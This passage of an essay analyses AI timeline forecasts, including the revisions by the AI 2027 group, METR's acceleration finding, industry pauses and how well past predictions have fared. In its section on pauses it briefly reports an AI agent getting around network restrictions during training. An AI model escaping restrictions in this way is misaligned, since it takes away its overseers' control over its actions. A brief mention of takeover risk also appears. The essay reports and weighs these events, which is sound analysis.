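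The August update was smaller. The forecasters found that time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates for an automated coder, which they took as mildly encouraging. All three trends rose during the same boom and would probably slow down together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree much more than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that an automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070. Since they share a model and most of their evidence, the difference must come mainly from their judgements about the inputs and about how far to trust the model. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that, on the measurable predictions in *AI 2027*, progress had reached about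 75% of the scenario's pace by July.

### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months after the August update, the group moved its dates again, mainly because METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had nearly doubled, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

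Kokotajlo and his colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and his colleagues expected it later than he did.

They reached the new dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out gives late 2027, and its employees' estimates of their own productivity give mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their existing model in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In these runs, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027.

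The February date is probably the least reliable. If something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, either the event was unlikely or the model is wrong. Keeping only the runs that match assumes that those few runs are a good guide to what comes next. When the forecasters also required the runs to show a speedup of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later. They looked into why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

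The other dates provide little independent support, since nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if overall progress had sped up by as little as 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, the share METR estimated, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24. Zvi mentions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. At the low end of METR's range, then, AI's contribution would be within what a well-informed forecaster had expected, and there would be little reason to move the date by a year or more.

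METR also found no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that might stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind about this several times during the study and has no confidence in the conclusion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings but thought the size of AI's effect on the company's research was hard to determine.

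### Dates that assume nobody slows down

The August forecasts assume that companies go "as fast as is technically feasible", and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Cotra's 2020 model also left out events that might halt research. These are estimates of when AI could arrive if nobody chose to wait, although some companies did so in 2026.

In August OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September, after an agent got around network restrictions during training, the company said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported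 him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

Pauses like these probably don't change the dates much. A two-week halt delays a company by about two weeks, or less if its researchers use the time to prepare experiments. A company that postpones a release can still use the model internally, where an automated coder would first appear. When one company stops, the date changes only if no rival reaches the milestone first. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, a period that includes its pause and Amodei's appeal.

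Lifland and colleagues' forecast doesn't cover an industry-wide pause of a year or more, so it wouldn't have been wrong if such a pause happened and no superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027. They want such a pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies aren't on track to make a superhuman researcher safe. A reader who wants the overall odds has to add her own estimate of how likely a slowdown is. For example, if she thinks a superhuman researcher has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 at full speed, and that there's a 30% chance of a pause long enough to prevent it, her overall probability is 70% of 60%, or 42%.

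## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Nobody can yet grade a forecast that puts AGI in 2032 or 2047, a problem Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses. A weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days when she gave a 30% chance of rain, but AGI forecasters have no such record. All the AGI forecasts whose dates have passed were wrong, at least by the stricter definitions. This is limited evidence, because until AGI arrives, any forecast old enough to check must be wrong. Forecasts of smaller things, such as test scores and revenue, are better evidence of forecasters' accuracy.

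### Early predictions

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had brought the Logic Theorist to Dartmouth, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do", which is close to the definition of HLMI. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said he was misquoted.

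The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, lists more failed predictions. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century, and the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. The catalogue includes only predictions that have failed or are still open, so it can't show how often people were right. Good's entry is also a little unfair to him, because "more probable than not" could mean 55%, and someone who gives 55% should expect to be wrong almost half the time.

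Simon and Newell had seen programs make quick progress at chess and logic, which people find hard, and seem to have assumed that the rest of intelligence would be no harder. But machines took much longer to manage vision, movement and common sense, even though these come easily to people. Someone who now extrapolates from AI's progress in mathematics to all human work may be repeating this mistake, although today's models can do far more outside mathematics than the Logic Theorist could outside logic.

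In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular joke that people expect the technology to arrive just in time to save their own lives.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The error doesn't affect their finding that predictions cluster at around 20 years away, but that clustering may partly reflect who publishes predictions, since a researcher who thinks AGI is 150 years away has little reason to write about it.

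### Too slow on tests and sales

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast risks to humanity and some nearer events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, and the experts on AI gave an 8.6% chance. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold cutoff (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026).

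One surprise doesn't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries. The result favours the experts over the superforecasters by about 3.7 to 1 (8.6% against 2.3%), which is useful but not overwhelming evidence. However, the superforecasters had also given only about a 9%, 7% and 20% chance to the scores that models reached on three other tests by mid-2025. Four misses in the same direction are hard to put down to bad luck, even though they aren't independent. The tournament ended just before ChatGPT came out, and the methods behind the chatbots that followed raised scores on all four tests.

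The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel started in 2025, so its members already knew about ChatGPT and reasoning models, but most of them still underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, compares the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened. He had expected faster progress than most of the panel.

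| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
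| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, so the 94% score is hard to compare with a forecast about the original problems. But six months before the correction, scores had already passed the level Todd forecast, a year earlier than predicted.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. He also thought about test scores in percentage points, but they tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

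The second mistake is easy to make and can make a forecast very wrong. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 5% to 10% in six months. A forecaster who adds five points every six months expects 20% after another year and 30% after two. But the same rise slightly more than doubles the odds of solving a problem, from 1:19 to 1:9. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the score will be 33% after another year and 69% after two.

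Forecasts about mathematical research were even further off. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median estimate was that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI said in September 2026 that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd had put the chance of something like this happening by December 2027 at 7%. He credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted it. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

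Mathematicians haven't confirmed the Navier–Stokes result, and Todd says that could take several years. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described this as unverified too. But Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the proof exists in Lean, a language in which software checks every step, and that Anthropic has shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The software check makes a mistake in the reasoning much less likely, though people still have to check that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis.

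If either proof is correct, the researchers' median date was about 28 years too late. Alpöge took part, so one could object that AI didn't solve the problem alone. Even by that standard, the forecast would soon be wrong, given that OpenAI published hundreds of other new results in October.

### Too fast on replacing people

Company leaders and famous researchers have mostly made the opposite mistake, expecting progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger, a small site with no named author, grades well-known predictions and has two AI models check its verdicts. By September 2026 it had settled five of the eleven predictions it follows. One was correct, and the other four had expected progress too early.

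**Elon Musk** said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. He didn't say how to test this, so he could claim success based on AI's mathematical ability alone, and a critic could dispute it by citing the tasks that the best model still does worse than an ordinary office worker.

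Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. That October he said this was already true within Anthropic and at some of its customers. But in mid-2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of its code at about 80%, and the company's filing gives a figure above 90% only for September 2026. So the prediction took about 18 months to come true instead of six, even at Anthropic, where it was most likely to.

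**Sam Altman** wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger calls this a miss, which seems right about the effect on companies, but a prediction that something "may" happen can't really be wrong. The goals he set for OpenAI in October 2025 are easier to check: an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* notes that he called the researcher an "internal goal" and admitted that the company might miss it. OpenAI says it met the first goal on time, though it defined the goal and judged the result itself.

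Geoffrey Hinton has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger reports that the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. That growth doesn't show whether radiologists read scans better than AI, but AI couldn't do a radiologist's whole job in 2021. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. In 2023 he shortened his estimate for the arrival of general AI from 30–50 years to 5–20 years, because language models had improved much faster than he expected.

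It is too early to judge the forecasts of Google DeepMind's co-founders. Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. In 2011, Shane Legg expected human-level AI around 2028, and in 2023 he still gave it a 50% chance by then. If AGI arrives in 2028, Legg will have the most impressive record of anyone mentioned here, but if it doesn't, he won't have been wrong, because he gave even odds.

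### Was almost everyone too slow?

Todd concludes that nearly all forecasters underestimated the last 18 months of progress, except company leaders, who he thinks were slightly too optimistic. He suggests expecting what those leaders promise in six months to take six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction about code falls at the slow end of that range. Musk's original deadline was about 20 months away when he set it, so tripling that time would move it to 2029.

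The Ledger, by contrast, makes forecasters look far too optimistic, largely because it collects "the loudest public predictions". Predictions of little change, such as radiologists keeping their jobs, rarely get attention. Todd's review has the opposite problem. Most of its questions come from a forecasting panel that needed results it could measure within a year or two, so it asked about test scores, revenue and use. Companies work hard to raise all of these, and the panel's organisers prefer tests on which the best models still do badly, because a test on which models already score 95% leaves little room for improvement.

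The worst misses, on the olympiad, FrontierMath, competitive programming and the Millennium problems, are also related. All four involve answers that a computer or an examiner can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such problems. Forecasters who underestimated that method would have missed on all four, so the misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

Todd's record supports this reading. Of his five formal forecasts, he missed two, both of test scores (FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro). His ranges for time horizon, revenue and AI-assisted work included what has happened so far. If all five were 80% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would still miss two or more about a quarter of the time. Revenue may turn out lower than he expected, since his median for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. Todd and most other forecasters were also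 right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that influential forecasts have overestimated how well AI does real research work. He compares these forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. Naam thinks benchmarks mislead because they need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, and so leave out much of the mess of real work.

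Four months of data from one company is weak evidence against a trend of several years. Staff may also give agents harder or vaguer tasks as the agents get better, which would hold down the success rate even while the models improved. Still, Naam's evidence is compatible with Todd's. Forecasters underestimated how quickly models would improve on well-defined problems, but that is little evidence about whether they also underestimated how soon AI will take over whole jobs, as most definitions of AGI require.

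How accurate *AI 2027* looks can depend heavily on which of its predictions are checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to 75%. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading company about 22 months after publication. At 75% of the pace, this would take 29 months and happen around September 2027. At 65%, it would happen in early 2028. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

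### Forecasts that keep moving

A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way she will change her mind. If she gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance but expects next year's news to bring her up to 60%, she already believes the evidence supports about 60% and should say so now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that people are updating their forecasts too slowly. The AI Impacts dates fit this pattern, since each survey has put HLMI earlier than the one before.

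Sarma and colleagues think the general shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction sites and models based on compute all show it. But these methods are not very independent, because everyone who answered a survey in 2023 and the forecasters on Metaculus had heard of ChatGPT.

People who follow AI most closely have moved their AGI forecasts back and forth. According to Wiblin (2026), the first reasoning models led many of them in early 2025 to expect AGI soon, but by the end of that year they expected it later than they had before those models came out. In 2026 their forecasts moved earlier again. Some of this was reasonable, since the evidence changed, but people who move their dates by years in both directions within 18 months have probably overreacted at least once.

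News reports made one of these swings look larger than it was. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that the *AI 2027* forecasters had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that this and several other reports compared two different things. The 2027 date was the year the forecasters thought most likely, while the new one came from running their model with Lifland's median settings rather than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was already 2028 when the scenario came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In November 2025 he said "around 2030", a shift of about two years if both dates refer to the same milestone.

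In November 2026 the same forecasters returned to predicting 2027, and many others followed. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the magazine Defense One that experts now thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved that month from about 2030 to 2027. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down.

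Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who interviewed Sutskever and Karpathy, now expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind partly because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and partly because he watched AI improve in fields where answers can be checked, which convinced him that AI research would go the same way. The early predictions are a reason to be careful about that inference, although much of AI research can be checked, since researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate.

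Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people surprised in November hadn't been paying attention. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. He agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people have gone too far.

OpenAI's data, released later that month, give some support to that worry. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI used a metric similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving. Its report also contained more data than METR's heavily redacted one. If two companies with comparable models and similar tools get such different results, either Anthropic is using AI much better or one of the measurements is inaccurate.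 A forecaster who moved her date by three years because of Anthropic's figure should probably reverse part of that change.

### From test scores to AGI dates

The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions that had been settled from its 2022 tournament was hardly related to how much risk they expected by 2100. The accurate forecasters disagreed with one another about the long run about as much as everyone else did, so short-range accuracy is little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

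One reason is that anyone can look up a FrontierMath score, whereas people who define AGI differently may never agree on whether it has arrived. Sarma and colleagues found that people still disagree when they use the same definition and information, so better wording would help with only part of the problem.

If a few hundred people publish dates for AGI spread between 2027 and 2100, several are bound to be close when it arrives, so an accurate date may reflect luck rather than foresight. Forecasters' reasons may matter more than their dates. For example, someone who expected larger models to produce AGI in 2028 would be right by accident if a new learning method produced it that year.

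Incentives also affect what people say. A chief executive who is raising money benefits from promising AGI soon, and a professor who has spent her career on another method has reasons to think it is far away. Organisations that warn about AI get more attention when the danger seems close. Mother Jones reports that one of the METR report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the study and declined it. METR takes no money from AI companies and now requires staff to withdraw from a study in that situation, but it still depends on Anthropic for access. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, which is difficult when only those organisations have the data.

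Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. For decades the chip industry used Moore's law as a timetable, and companies helped make it true by spending whatever it took to keep up. A forecast of AGI by 2030 may likewise help make itself true if it persuades investors to pay for more data centres. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. The November dates from Lifland and colleagues would do this if they helped bring about the pause that the forecasters want.

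Even when two forecasters agree on the question, it can be hard to tell from the outcome who is better. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher whose median for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as 60%, the result will favour him by 60 to 20, or 3 to 1, if it happens, and Erdil by 80 to 40, or 2 to 1, if it doesn't. Neither ratio would be enough to show who is the better forecaster.

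Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 may be more useful because they can be checked sooner and there can be many of them. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online game shop Steam, and robots that can do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil's predictions come true in 2027 but superintelligence does not arrive, that would fit his view well, though Kokotajlo could fairly reply that he never gave superintelligence in 2027 a probability of 100%.
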